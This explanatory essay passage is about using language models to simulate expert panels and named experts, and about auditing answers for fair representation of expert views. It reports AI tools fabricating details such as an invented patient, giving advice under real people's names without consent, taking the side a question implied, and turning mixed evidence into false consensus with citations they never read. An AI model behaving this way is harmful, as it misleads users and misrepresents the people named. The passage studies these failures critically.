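A much larger study restored some of the variety. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of American public companies and rate their optimism about the economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 real responses to a regular survey between 2002 and 2025. They gave the model the executive's job title, details of the company and web search, and told it to ignore anything after the survey date. If the executive had answered before, they also gave it up to 12 of that person's recent scores.

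Across 93 quarters, the standard deviation of the simulated scores was on average about 25 per cent smaller than that of the real ones. The simulated spread was only 26 per cent of the human spread for executives answering for the first time, but 90 per cent for those with earlier scores.

The earlier scores also helped the simulation distinguish between executives. The model's ratings explained about 10 per cent of the variation in the real ones when it had no earlier scores from the person, 33 per cent when it had one to three, and 49 per cent when it had more. In a separate test, company details and web search together explained no more than 10 per cent, while the person's earlier scores alone explained 31 per cent.

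*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result for the general public. When models had 28 of a person's other survey answers, their answers varied about 84 per cent as much as people's did, measured by variance. The table converts the results of three studies to standard deviations, so its figures are approximate.

| Study | What the model knew about each person | Simulated spread, as a share of the human spread |
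|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, first-time respondents | Job and company, plus web search | 26% |
| Shi and Haupt | University, doctorate, specialisms and interests | 65–83% |
| Graham and colleagues, returning respondents | Job and company, web search and the person's earlier scores | 90% |
| *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* | 28 of the person's answers to other questions | 92% |

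These studies used different models and questions, so the amount of information can't account for every difference. The philosophers' figure may also overstate how well the model reproduces real disagreement. A company's size and industry tell the model little about how optimistic its finance chief is, so the simulated newcomers' views cluster together. A philosopher's specialism is a strong clue, but the model exaggerates it, so some of the variety among simulated philosophers comes from stereotypes. A panel could therefore match the spread of human views perfectly while assigning those views to the wrong people.

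Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a similar weakness in simulated respondents to a survey of 30 European countries. The models captured differences between countries but almost nothing about individuals. Even the country results were predicted better by a regional average taken from real survey data than by the models.

The simulated finance chiefs still can't replace the survey. Their accuracy comes largely from executives' real answers, and Graham and colleagues expect it to decline if executives stop answering. Executives also know about orders and board decisions that never become public. Someone simulating experts on a new question usually has no earlier answers to it, so their case is closer to the first row of the table than to the third.

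### When the averages match

The most favourable study of simulated experts, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), used a survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. The participants had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The study then prompted GPT-3.5 to play each participant. The prompts for physicists covered their field, experience and type of work, while those for philosophers included the position they said they held on scientific realism.

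The simulated averages differed from the real ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The newer GPT-5-nano did about as well as GPT-4 on the physicists. The result for physicists is impressive because the prompt contained nothing about their philosophical opinions. The model also reproduced the physicists' stronger leaning towards realism, but understated how much they differed from the philosophers.

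Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the real and simulated experts hold very similar views on average, but they found that the simulated views varied much less. The standard deviations were 14.7 points smaller for the simulated physicists and 12.2 points smaller for the simulated philosophers. Real experts often spread out across the whole scale or gathered near one end, while the simulated ones clustered around a middle value, so an accurate average can hide deep disagreement, as a pooled probability can.

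The simulated experts were also more consistent than real ones, in that they were less likely to agree with both a realist statement and one that conflicts with it. This misrepresents the field, because a reader would think that it divides into tidy schools, when many of its members combine ideas from several.

These results are compatible with Shi and Haupt's, because a model can roughly estimate a profession's average view and still be poor at showing who disagrees with it, or by how much.

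### Letting the panel talk

Some people go further and ask simulated experts to discuss a question until they reach a conclusion. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared simulated discussions with real ones among lay people working on the Wason card puzzle, in which players choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao recreated 100 groups. Each simulated member represented one real member and started from the answer that person had given before the discussion.

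Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 per cent of simulated groups using a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6 per cent using the same model in reasoning mode. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy, either. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, so that the model could not just recognise a famous puzzle, almost all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

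Hiding the other members' messages cut full agreement in chat mode from 87 to 31 per cent, which is a good reason to collect answers separately. Hiding them made little difference in reasoning mode, where members still agreed in 91 per cent of groups because each tended to solve the puzzle in the same way.

Simulated participants can also hold on to their opinions more stubbornly than real ones. Shao found this in a small test on a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups. So few groups provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that no fixed correction will work for every simulated discussion.

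### Why ten personas are not ten experts

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Ten real experts judge it independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Nine answer yes and one answers no. The calculation used earlier for independent experts gives odds of (7/3)⁸, or about 880 to 1, in favour of yes.

Now suppose one model plays all ten. Its training makes it lean towards one answer on each question of this kind, and that answer is right 70 per cent of the time. Each persona gives that answer nine times in ten. If nine personas answer yes, the model almost certainly leans towards yes. But the reader has learned nothing else, so the chance that yes is correct is only 70 per cent. Adding another hundred personas would make the reader surer of which way the model leans, but it wouldn't make the model's answer any more likely to be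 right.

| Who answers | Result | Probability that "yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experts | Nine say yes | 99.9% |
| Ten personas from one model | Nine say yes | 70% |

Using several models helps only to the extent that their leanings differ. In Gürdal and Torul's tests, the choice of company made little difference to how often models agreed. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that mixing three companies' models increased the variety of ideas by 15 and 34 per cent in two kinds of group where some members had more authority, but gave no benefit in groups of equals. A group can also produce more varied ideas without being right more often.

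### What a simulated panel is good for

An argument can be checked even if a model produced it. Suppose a model playing a restaurant owner generates the argument that higher pay might reduce staff turnover and save money on hiring. Someone writing an answer about the minimum wage, who may not have thought of that, can consider whether it makes sense, look for evidence, and search for an economist who has made the point. If they don't find one, the answer can still include the argument as a possibility, without attributing it to anyone. Karpathy's advice works well for finding arguments, because a list of arguments doesn't need to reflect how many people hold each one.

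Giarimpampa and colleagues also accept simulated experts for suggesting hypotheses and for testing a questionnaire before real experts see it. If the personas interpret a question in two different ways, real experts might too, and researchers can still easily reword it at that stage. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera are more hopeful and suggest that simulated populations could in some cases partly replace human ones. Their results support this only when a rough average is enough and an error of eight or nine points is acceptable.

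Simulated votes should not be counted as evidence of expert opinion. "Seven out of ten simulated economists opposed the rise" reads like a poll result, but no economist took part, and a different set of personas might have changed the result. If no poll exists, the answer should state that. It can also include the model's own estimate of how the field divides, if the figure is labeled as an estimate.

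## Speaking in the name of a real person

A persona such as "a labour economist who trusts competitive markets" doesn't refer to any particular person. If the same generated text appears under a living economist's name, readers will take it as that economist's view.

### Four uses of a name

A system can quote a person, paraphrase them and cite a source, infer what they would say, or speak as them. For example, a user might ask what Ana Ruiz, an invented economist, thinks of a minimum wage rise planned in one city next year. In her only paper on the minimum wage, Ruiz found that a 2015 rise reduced restaurant jobs in one state by 2 per cent.

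| Use | Example | Evidence needed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | "Restaurants lost 2 per cent of their jobs" | The exact words, in a document that shows Ruiz wrote or said them | Quotation marks, name, date and link |
| Paraphrase | Ruiz found that the 2015 rise reduced restaurant jobs by 2 per cent | A passage that supports the claim, including its limits | Name, date and link |
| Infer | Ruiz's 2015 finding suggests that she would expect some job losses in the city | A recorded view, and a reason to extend it to the new question | "Inferred from her 2015 finding", in the system's own voice |
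| Speak as | "I expect your city's restaurants to cut jobs" | Ruiz's permission, plus the evidence above for each statement | "AI simulation of Ana Ruiz" beside every reply, with its sources and whether she authorised it |

Quotations and paraphrases report something Ruiz said, though a program still has to check them because assistants alter quotations. An inference is the system's own reasoning about Ruiz. Speaking as Ruiz adds no evidence, because each first-person sentence is still based on a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference, and readers can't tell which when the system writes "I".

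Inferences also quickly become less reliable as they depend on more assumptions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Ruiz still stands by her finding, and a 70 per cent chance that she would apply it to this city if she does. The chance that both are true is only 56 per cent, but "I expect your city's restaurants to cut jobs" sounds more certain than that.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

The writing assistant Grammarly has about 40 million daily users. In August 2025 its owner, now called Superhuman, launched Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool* reports that the company seems to have added the famous names some time after the launch.

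The investigative journalist Julia Angwin was one of the experts. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what a customer saw. The tool displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short summary of her career. Comments under her name, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared beside passages of the draft. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, with a button that inserted sample text.

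Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that ordinary language models chose people who might give useful feedback on the draft, picked out their most interesting works and wrote advice based on those. The experts included Stephen King and the feminist writer bell hooks, who died in 2021. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that they also included obscure academics, and that none of the experts appears to have given permission.

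Angwin learned of it on 9 March 2026 from Casey Newton, another of the experts, whose article *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will…* appeared in the newsletter Platformer. Superhuman first offered to remove anyone who asked by email, but this was little use to people who didn't know the tool was using their names, and the company had not published a list of the names. On 11 March it announced that it was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued the same day in federal court in New York. She seeks to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, a group of hundreds of people or more, according to the complaint.

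Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief and another of the experts, suggested to Mehrotra that the company had withdrawn the feature only because of the lawsuit. Mehrotra said the company announced the withdrawal well before the lawsuit. Times Higher Education also reports that the announcement came first, but only by hours.

Mehrotra apologised and called Expert Review a bad feature for both experts and users, but he maintains that the legal claims have no merit. He argues that people who publish hope others will use their work and credit them, which requires using their names. Each suggestion linked to a specific work, and notices at the top and bottom of the panel said that Superhuman had no relationship with the people named, so he considers this attribution rather than impersonation.

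The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. As of June 2026, the legal news database Law360's entry *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no coverage after the filing. It therefore shows no ruling, settlement or decision to let the case proceed as a class action, though only the court's docket could rule these out.

### What the lawsuit claims and what it leaves out

The complaint makes four claims. Three concern the right of publicity, under California's common law, a California statute and a New York statute. The fourth is unjust enrichment, the claim that Superhuman should not keep money it made from other people's names. Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that a copyright claim depends on whether a company copied someone's work, while a publicity claim depends on whether it used someone's identity commercially without consent.

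Nilay Patel made the same point to Mehrotra. Mehrotra's defence against a charge of impersonation doesn't answer a claim about commercial use. The New York statute requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name "for the purposes of trade". A notice that the experts were not involved might help Superhuman against a charge of deceiving customers, but it doesn't meet the requirement for written consent.

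The complaint alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers believe the experts were involved. But the suit is on behalf of the experts, and none of its four claims is for misleading consumers. Customers who felt cheated would have to bring a separate case.

The claims also don't depend on whether the advice matched what the experts think. Even if every comment had been exactly what Angwin would have written, Superhuman would still have used her name without asking. A non-commercial website that invented opinions for her might mislead its readers just as badly but fall outside these laws.

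The complaint about accuracy is separate, and the evidence for it is strong. *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026) describes a suggestion made under Angwin's name for a news article about hospital websites that sent private medical details to Facebook. It proposed opening with the story of a patient called Laura, whom the tool had made up. A reporter who took that advice would be fabricating news, and Angwin told readers of The New York Times that it could end a journalist's career. Patel's simulated self recommended adding emotional words to a headline, advice he said he had never given anyone in more than 15 years as an editor. Other advice was merely bland. A reviewer in Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* submitted an old philosophy paper and received a suggestion to add a modern example, presented as an idea inspired by John Dewey.

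Mehrotra largely conceded this point, agreeing that an editor's methods are very hard to work out from published articles, which don't show what the editor changed. This undermines his defence, because an attribution is accurate only if the person holds the view, and a link to one of Angwin's articles shows only that she wrote the article. Customers can't tell from "inspired by" whether she would agree with the advice.

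### The model of Daniel Dennett

Expert Review worked from whatever its models could gather about hundreds of people. A better test of imitation would use one person who had published a great deal and was willing to help. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser ran such a test with Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). With his permission, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on his writing.

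They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each. They rejected outputs only on mechanical grounds, such as the wrong length, and never for poor quality. Then they asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time, while the researchers had predicted 80 per cent. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The other 98 participants, recruited from the general public, scored close to chance. On two questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

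The result is less impressive for the model than it first sounds, because if experts chose Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time, each of the four generated answers fooled them only about 12 per cent of the time on average. But a chatbot's reader sees one answer and has no real one to compare it with, so a false answer is harder to notice.

Even if a model fooled every expert, that would not show that Dennett agreed with its answers. The participants were judging who wrote an answer, and they could go by vocabulary, favourite examples and tone. If someone took a paragraph in which Dennett defends a kind of free will and reversed only its conclusion, it would still sound like him. A clumsy answer may also state his position correctly even though nobody mistakes it for his.

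Dennett told Vice in 2022 that most of the machine's answers were pretty good and that he would endorse a few of the best, but that a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. He died in April 2024, so nobody can ask him about new answers.

### Predicting what a particular person thinks

Other researchers have compared people's simulated answers with their real ones. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and had it answer as that person, using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

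The widely quoted accuracy of 85 per cent is the model's score divided by people's own consistency. The model matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time, and when the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The ratio is a fair way to judge the method, since no simulation can be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. But a reader who wants to know what one person thinks needs the 69 per cent figure, which means the model was wrong on nearly a third of the questions.

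A large 2025 test by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues was less encouraging. They simulated individuals using each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the simulations' answers with the people's across 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's averaged only about 0.2. The simulations' answers also varied too little, as in simulated panels.

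The people in both studies were ordinary members of the public. Experts leave a longer public record, but it covers the subjects they chose to write about. In *Blind Judgement* (2023), Sil Hamilton trained a separate model on each of nine US Supreme Court justices' written opinions and had the models vote on cases. The models did better than random guessing, but so would always predicting that the Court will overturn the lower court's decision, which it does in roughly two-thirds of the cases it hears.

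None of this supports presenting a prediction of someone's view as their actual view. But it suggests that a long, recent interview with the person is much more useful than their job title for making such predictions, and that interview requires their cooperation.

### What consent settles

Some experts do cooperate. The philosopher Peter Singer, best known for *Animal Liberation*, has authorised Peter Singer AI, a chatbot that discusses ethics based on his work. It can answer far more people than Singer could, at any hour, and can help people who would never read his books find the argument they need. Singer can also object if it misrepresents him. Superhuman now wants experts to build their own agents on its platform for a share of the revenue, and Mehrotra says several already have.

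A person's consent determines whether a company may use their name, and it can also set terms such as which writings the system draws on, who gets paid and how the person can withdraw. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that a person must consent to both the creation and the continuing use of their digital duplicate, and that the people who talk to it must know what it is.

A person's permission doesn't make a simulation accurate. Singer cannot read every conversation, and approving a project doesn't mean approving each sentence. The label should therefore read "authorised by Peter Singer", not "Peter Singer says", unless he has reviewed the particular answer.

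Singer has also changed his views. For decades he defended preference utilitarianism, which judges acts by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, but by 2014 he had moved to hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges them by pleasure and suffering. A chatbot that draws on all his books might give either as his present view. Each answer should include the date of the work it draws on, and the developer should let the person mark a view as withdrawn. After the person dies, the label should give the date of the last writing the simulation draws on, because the simulation can still answer questions about events the person never saw.

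Those questions are the hardest for an authorised simulation, because people consult it partly to hear about things the person never discussed. If it can base an answer only on a general principle in Singer's work, it should stop speaking as Singer and say that it is inferring.

### When to say there is no record

A system should attribute a view to a named person only if it can cite a document in which that person answers the question asked or says something that plainly commits them to an answer. Otherwise, it should say that it has found no record of their view. This applies even if the model appears to have learned one in training or the person has authorised a simulation. If the person withdrew the view in a later document, the system should report it as a past view and give the dates of both documents.

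When it finds no record, the system can still offer the nearest thing the person did say. It should add an inference only if it can give the reason in a sentence or so and name what might make it wrong. For the city's minimum wage, that would produce:

I found no statement by Ana Ruiz on this plan. Her only paper on the subject found that a 2015 rise in another state reduced restaurant jobs by 2 per cent. So she might expect some losses here, but local wages may differ, and she may have changed her mind since.

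## Testing whether an answer represents the experts fairly

Suppose a chatbot answers the minimum-wage question in three sentences, each with a link:

> Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find that higher minimum wages reduce employment, while Dube and Lindner find no effect. Most economists agree with Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez.

The answer names real economists, covers two sides and cites sources, but its second sentence is wrong and its third is unsupported. An auditor can catch both faults in five steps: split the answer into claims, check each claim against every source, check each attribution, compare the views it covers with a reference set, and compare the stated weight of opinion with survey evidence.

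### The five steps on a short answer

The second sentence claims both that minimum wages have no effect on employment and that Dube and Lindner say so. The auditor should list these claims separately, because an answer can accurately report a mistaken view. The auditor should also keep each claim's qualifiers, or a careful sentence will look like an overstatement.

Checking a claim against every source the answer cites takes longer than checking only the page linked to that claim, but it finds more problems. The linked page may support the claim while another page, cited two sentences later, contradicts it.

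To check an attribution, the auditor opens the document in which the expert states the view and compares its content, strength and date with those in the answer. Dube and Lindner describe the effects as very modest and sometimes positive, so "no effect" misreports them, though it sounds close. When several AI agents share the work, their notes are worth checking too. In one case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the agent writing the report paraphrased a note that cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire shareholders, but left the citation out. In another, the finished report cited a different World Bank document from the one in the notes.

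The reference set is a list of the positions experts hold, which someone draws up without looking at the answer. In the Chicago panel's vote on the minimum wage, 38 per cent agreed, 27 per cent were uncertain and 36 per cent disagreed, so the reference set has three positions. The chatbot's answer leaves out the uncertain economists.

The same vote is the nearest evidence on the last sentence, which says "most economists agree" with Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. The vote shows no majority. The panel was not voting on their paper, so the result can't strictly refute the sentence, but the answer should drop it or give the panel's figures.

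### DeepTRACE and its two matrices

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated much of the second step in an audit of AI search tools and deep-research tools, which run many searches and write a long report. For each answer, its program fills in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix, C, has a 1 where the statement cites the source. The support matrix, S, has a 1 where the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

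The table combines the two grids for the three-sentence answer, on the assumption that the last sentence links to a news article that reports only Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's finding.

| Statement | Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's paper | Dube and Lindner's paper | News article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find job losses | Cited, supports | – | Supports |
| Dube and Lindner find no effect | – | Cited | – |
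| Most economists agree with the first pair | – | – | Cited |

Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation is correct. The two main measures are

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS.

Here one of three citations is correct, so accuracy is 33 per cent. The answer cites one of the two supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 50 per cent. Two of the three statements count as unsupported because no source in their rows supports them. Other measures cover irrelevant statements, sources that the answer lists but never cites, and sources it doesn't need.

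The last two of the eight measures apply only to debate questions. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for the position in the question and at least one against it. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and its tone scores 5 out of 5 for confidence.

The researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems and published the results as of 27 August 2025. Of these, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The table shows the results for the deep-research tools.

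| Tool | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40 to 80 per cent. The lower end is uncertain, because Gemini's accuracy is 40.3 per cent in the paper's text but 50.3 per cent in its table.

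Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. 58 per cent of its citations were correct, but only 2.5 per cent of its relevant statements had support, even though a statement with a correct citation has support by definition. The figures would fit together most easily if nearly all the correct citations belonged to statements that the program classified as irrelevant. It classified 77.5 per cent of Perplexity's statements and 87.6 per cent of Gemini's as irrelevant, which seems too many for tools that people use to answer questions.

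Copilot's row shows how much the overconfidence measure depends on tone. Nearly all its debate answers took one side, but none used language strong enough to score a 5.

### When a one-sided answer is the right one

The one-sidedness measure doesn't distinguish settled questions from open ones. If someone asks why vaccines don't cause autism, a correct answer contains no serious statement for the other side, so DeepTRACE would count it as one-sided. A developer who trained a system to lower its score on such questions would be training it towards false balance. DeepTRACE reduces this problem by taking its questions from a website about controversies, but anyone who applies the measure to other questions has to remove the settled ones first.

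The measure is also easy to satisfy. An answer with 49 statements on one side and a single sentence on the other passes, and so does the flawed three-sentence answer above.

Many of the debate questions assume one side is right, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer that gives only the reasons the user asked for counts as one-sided, and that may be a fault even though the answer did what the user asked. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Deep Research opposite versions of the same debate question, it took whichever side the question implied, so two users with opposite assumptions would each have come away believing the evidence supported them.

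### How far to trust an automated judge

A language model made most of DeepTRACE's judgements, including about 80,000 on whether a source supported a statement. The model's confidence scores correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators on 100 answers. On 100 support judgements, the correlation was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate.

For yes-or-no judgements, a correlation of 0.62 can still leave many errors. If half the statements really had support and the judge erred equally in both directions, it would agree with people about 81 per cent of the time. A tool whose citations were 90 per cent accurate would then score only about 75 per cent (0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19). Large differences between tools would still show up despite errors of this size, but small ones might not.

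Judges also differ in strictness. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models as judges to check answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 found substantially more errors than Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because it was stricter about claims that exaggerate a source's certainty or scope. People reviewed 49 of the flagged claims and found no more than two false alarms per judge, which suggests that the lenient judges missed real errors. Reviewing only flagged claims can't show how many errors all three missed, so an auditor should also recheck some claims that the judges passed.

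### Results for newer systems

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of DeepTRACE on the systems that replaced those of August 2025, and results from other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of 100 research tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On another set of tasks, drawn from real Perplexity use, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. The paper also notes that such tests usually assume the links work, so an audit should start by opening them.

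*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) is the most relevant recent study. It defines a smoothed claim as one that draws a conclusion from several documents and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. A check for supporting sources would have passed this claim, because a paper the report cited did say that people preferred the first method's images. But a table in the same paper showed that method doing worse than the other on an automatic test.

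SmoothScore, a program by Singha Roy and colleagues, checks a claim in a report by searching every document the report cites, once for evidence that fits the claim and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. It groups the findings by topic, and a judge then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four sets of questions, the share of claims with such a score was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

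These measurements show that newer systems still turn mixed evidence into firm conclusions, which produces false consensus on disputed questions. One likely cause is that systems don't read what they cite. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, although it overstated mixed evidence less than most of the other systems. The measurements don't repeat DeepTRACE's, so they can't show whether the tools have improved since 2025.

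SmoothScore searches for contrary evidence only in the documents that the report cites, so a system that cites just one camp's papers can score well. An auditor can correct for this by adding documents from the other camps before running the check.

### ConflictScore, with a worked example

A SmoothScore rating depends on a judge's overall impression of the evidence. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that anyone can recompute from the labels. Their program splits an answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The conflict count is the share of claims with a conflict. The conflict ratio is the average, over all claims, of

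contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

Lower is better for both. The table shows an imagined answer about the minimum wage.

| Claim | Documents supporting | Documents contradicting | Conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers respond to higher wage costs in several ways | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
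| Any job losses are small | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Most of the losses are in restaurants | 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Some employers have the power to hold wages down | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |

Three of the five claims have a conflict, so the count is 0.60. The ratios add up to 1.50, so the average is 0.30.

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, so answers that acknowledge a dispute score better. If the second claim were changed to "Studies disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment", all four documents would support it, and the scores would fall to 0.40 and 0.20. But "The minimum wage may reduce employment in some circumstances" would improve the scores by the same amount while giving the reader almost no information.

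The two scores can also move in opposite directions. If the answer had a sixth claim that all four documents contradicted, the ratio would rise to 0.42, but the count would fall to 0.50, because a claim with no support has no conflict under this definition. The count would improve even though the new claim was the worst in the answer, so an auditor should never report the count alone.

The labelling itself works well. The program correctly judged whether the documents conflicted in about 93 per cent of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and concluded that 28 came from wrong or outdated labels in the test data.

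### Why asking for balance barely helped

Liu and colleagues then used the measure to test whether prompting models to address disagreement helps. They gave three models conflicting documents on 100 topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules, including instructions to attribute information and point out conflicts. The table gives the average conflict counts.

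| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance lowered the count by less than 0.02 for every model, and Qwen's reports scored worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt. Adding a line to the system prompt will probably do little to fix false consensus.

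The measure may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules led models to write sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y". A reader would see a balanced account, but the program splits the sentence in two, and some documents contradict each half because it gives only one side. ConflictScore may therefore penalise the kind of attribution that helps readers most. For a claim of the form "A reports X", an auditor can avoid this by checking whether A does report X and not counting documents that merely disagree with X.

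ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, whatever its quality. In one test, the researchers told models about the conflicts it had found and asked them to answer again. Accuracy improved overall, but one model changed its correct answer, that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, after several documents said that chewing it was illegal. Copied pages cause a similar error. If the three documents that support "any job losses are small" all reprint one press release, there is only one source on each side, so the ratio for that claim should be 0.50 instead of 0.25.

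### What OvertonBench measures

Neither ConflictScore nor SmoothScore can detect a view that is missing from both the answer and its sources. To find such a view, an auditor needs a reference set of views from elsewhere. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one by asking people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on politics and the rest on topics such as family, work and religion.

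Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of the questions in their own words, then rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on statements that other participants had written. A program grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average, and the answer's score is the share of viewpoints it covers. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people in its group.

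The weighting can change scores substantially. On climate policy, OpenAI's o4-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each covered one of four viewpoints, so both had an unweighted score of 0.25. But about 80 per cent of participants held the view that o4-mini covered and about 5 per cent held the one that Llama covered, so their weighted scores were 0.80 and 0.05.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, with DeepSeek V3 highest. An answer may mention a view in a way that leaves the people who hold it feeling poorly represented, so these scores don't mean that the models left out about 60 per cent of the views.

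Some of the viewpoints are also held by very few participants. Each question had only about 60 participants, and one question, about firing government workers, produced 19 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.25 on diversity programmes came from satisfying a group with 1.7 per cent of the participants, which is one person in 60.

### The latest scores, and a weak link in them

As of June 2026, the project page by Poole-Dayan and colleagues covered the same eight models. The paper's appendix adds three newer models, tested only on the political questions and rated by a language model instead of people. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. Of all eleven models, Gemini 3 Pro scored lowest and the older o4-mini still scored highest, at 0.362. These scores are not comparable with the range for all 60 questions.

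Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, but this overstates how well the two agree. They replaced one model's human ratings at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each automated ranking were still human. Ranking all eight automated scores against all eight human ones gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Most of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is first in the automated ranking and seventh in the human one. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a similar rating error could move a new model from near the bottom to near the top.

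### Who decides which views belong

OvertonBench left out questions that need specialist knowledge, and its participants were members of the public. It therefore measures whether an answer represents American public opinion, and a high score is no evidence that a model represents economists or doctors well.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) took its reference views from Reddit threads instead. It found that models covered fewer views after a user revealed a belief, so an audit should ask each question at least twice, once neutrally and once with an opinion included. A peer reviewer objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and that the method mostly records whether a view is present, not how common it is. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

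The October 2026 review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* expresses the dependence on the reference set in two formulas:

coverage = reference views in the answer / all reference views

validity = reference views in the answer / all views in the answer.

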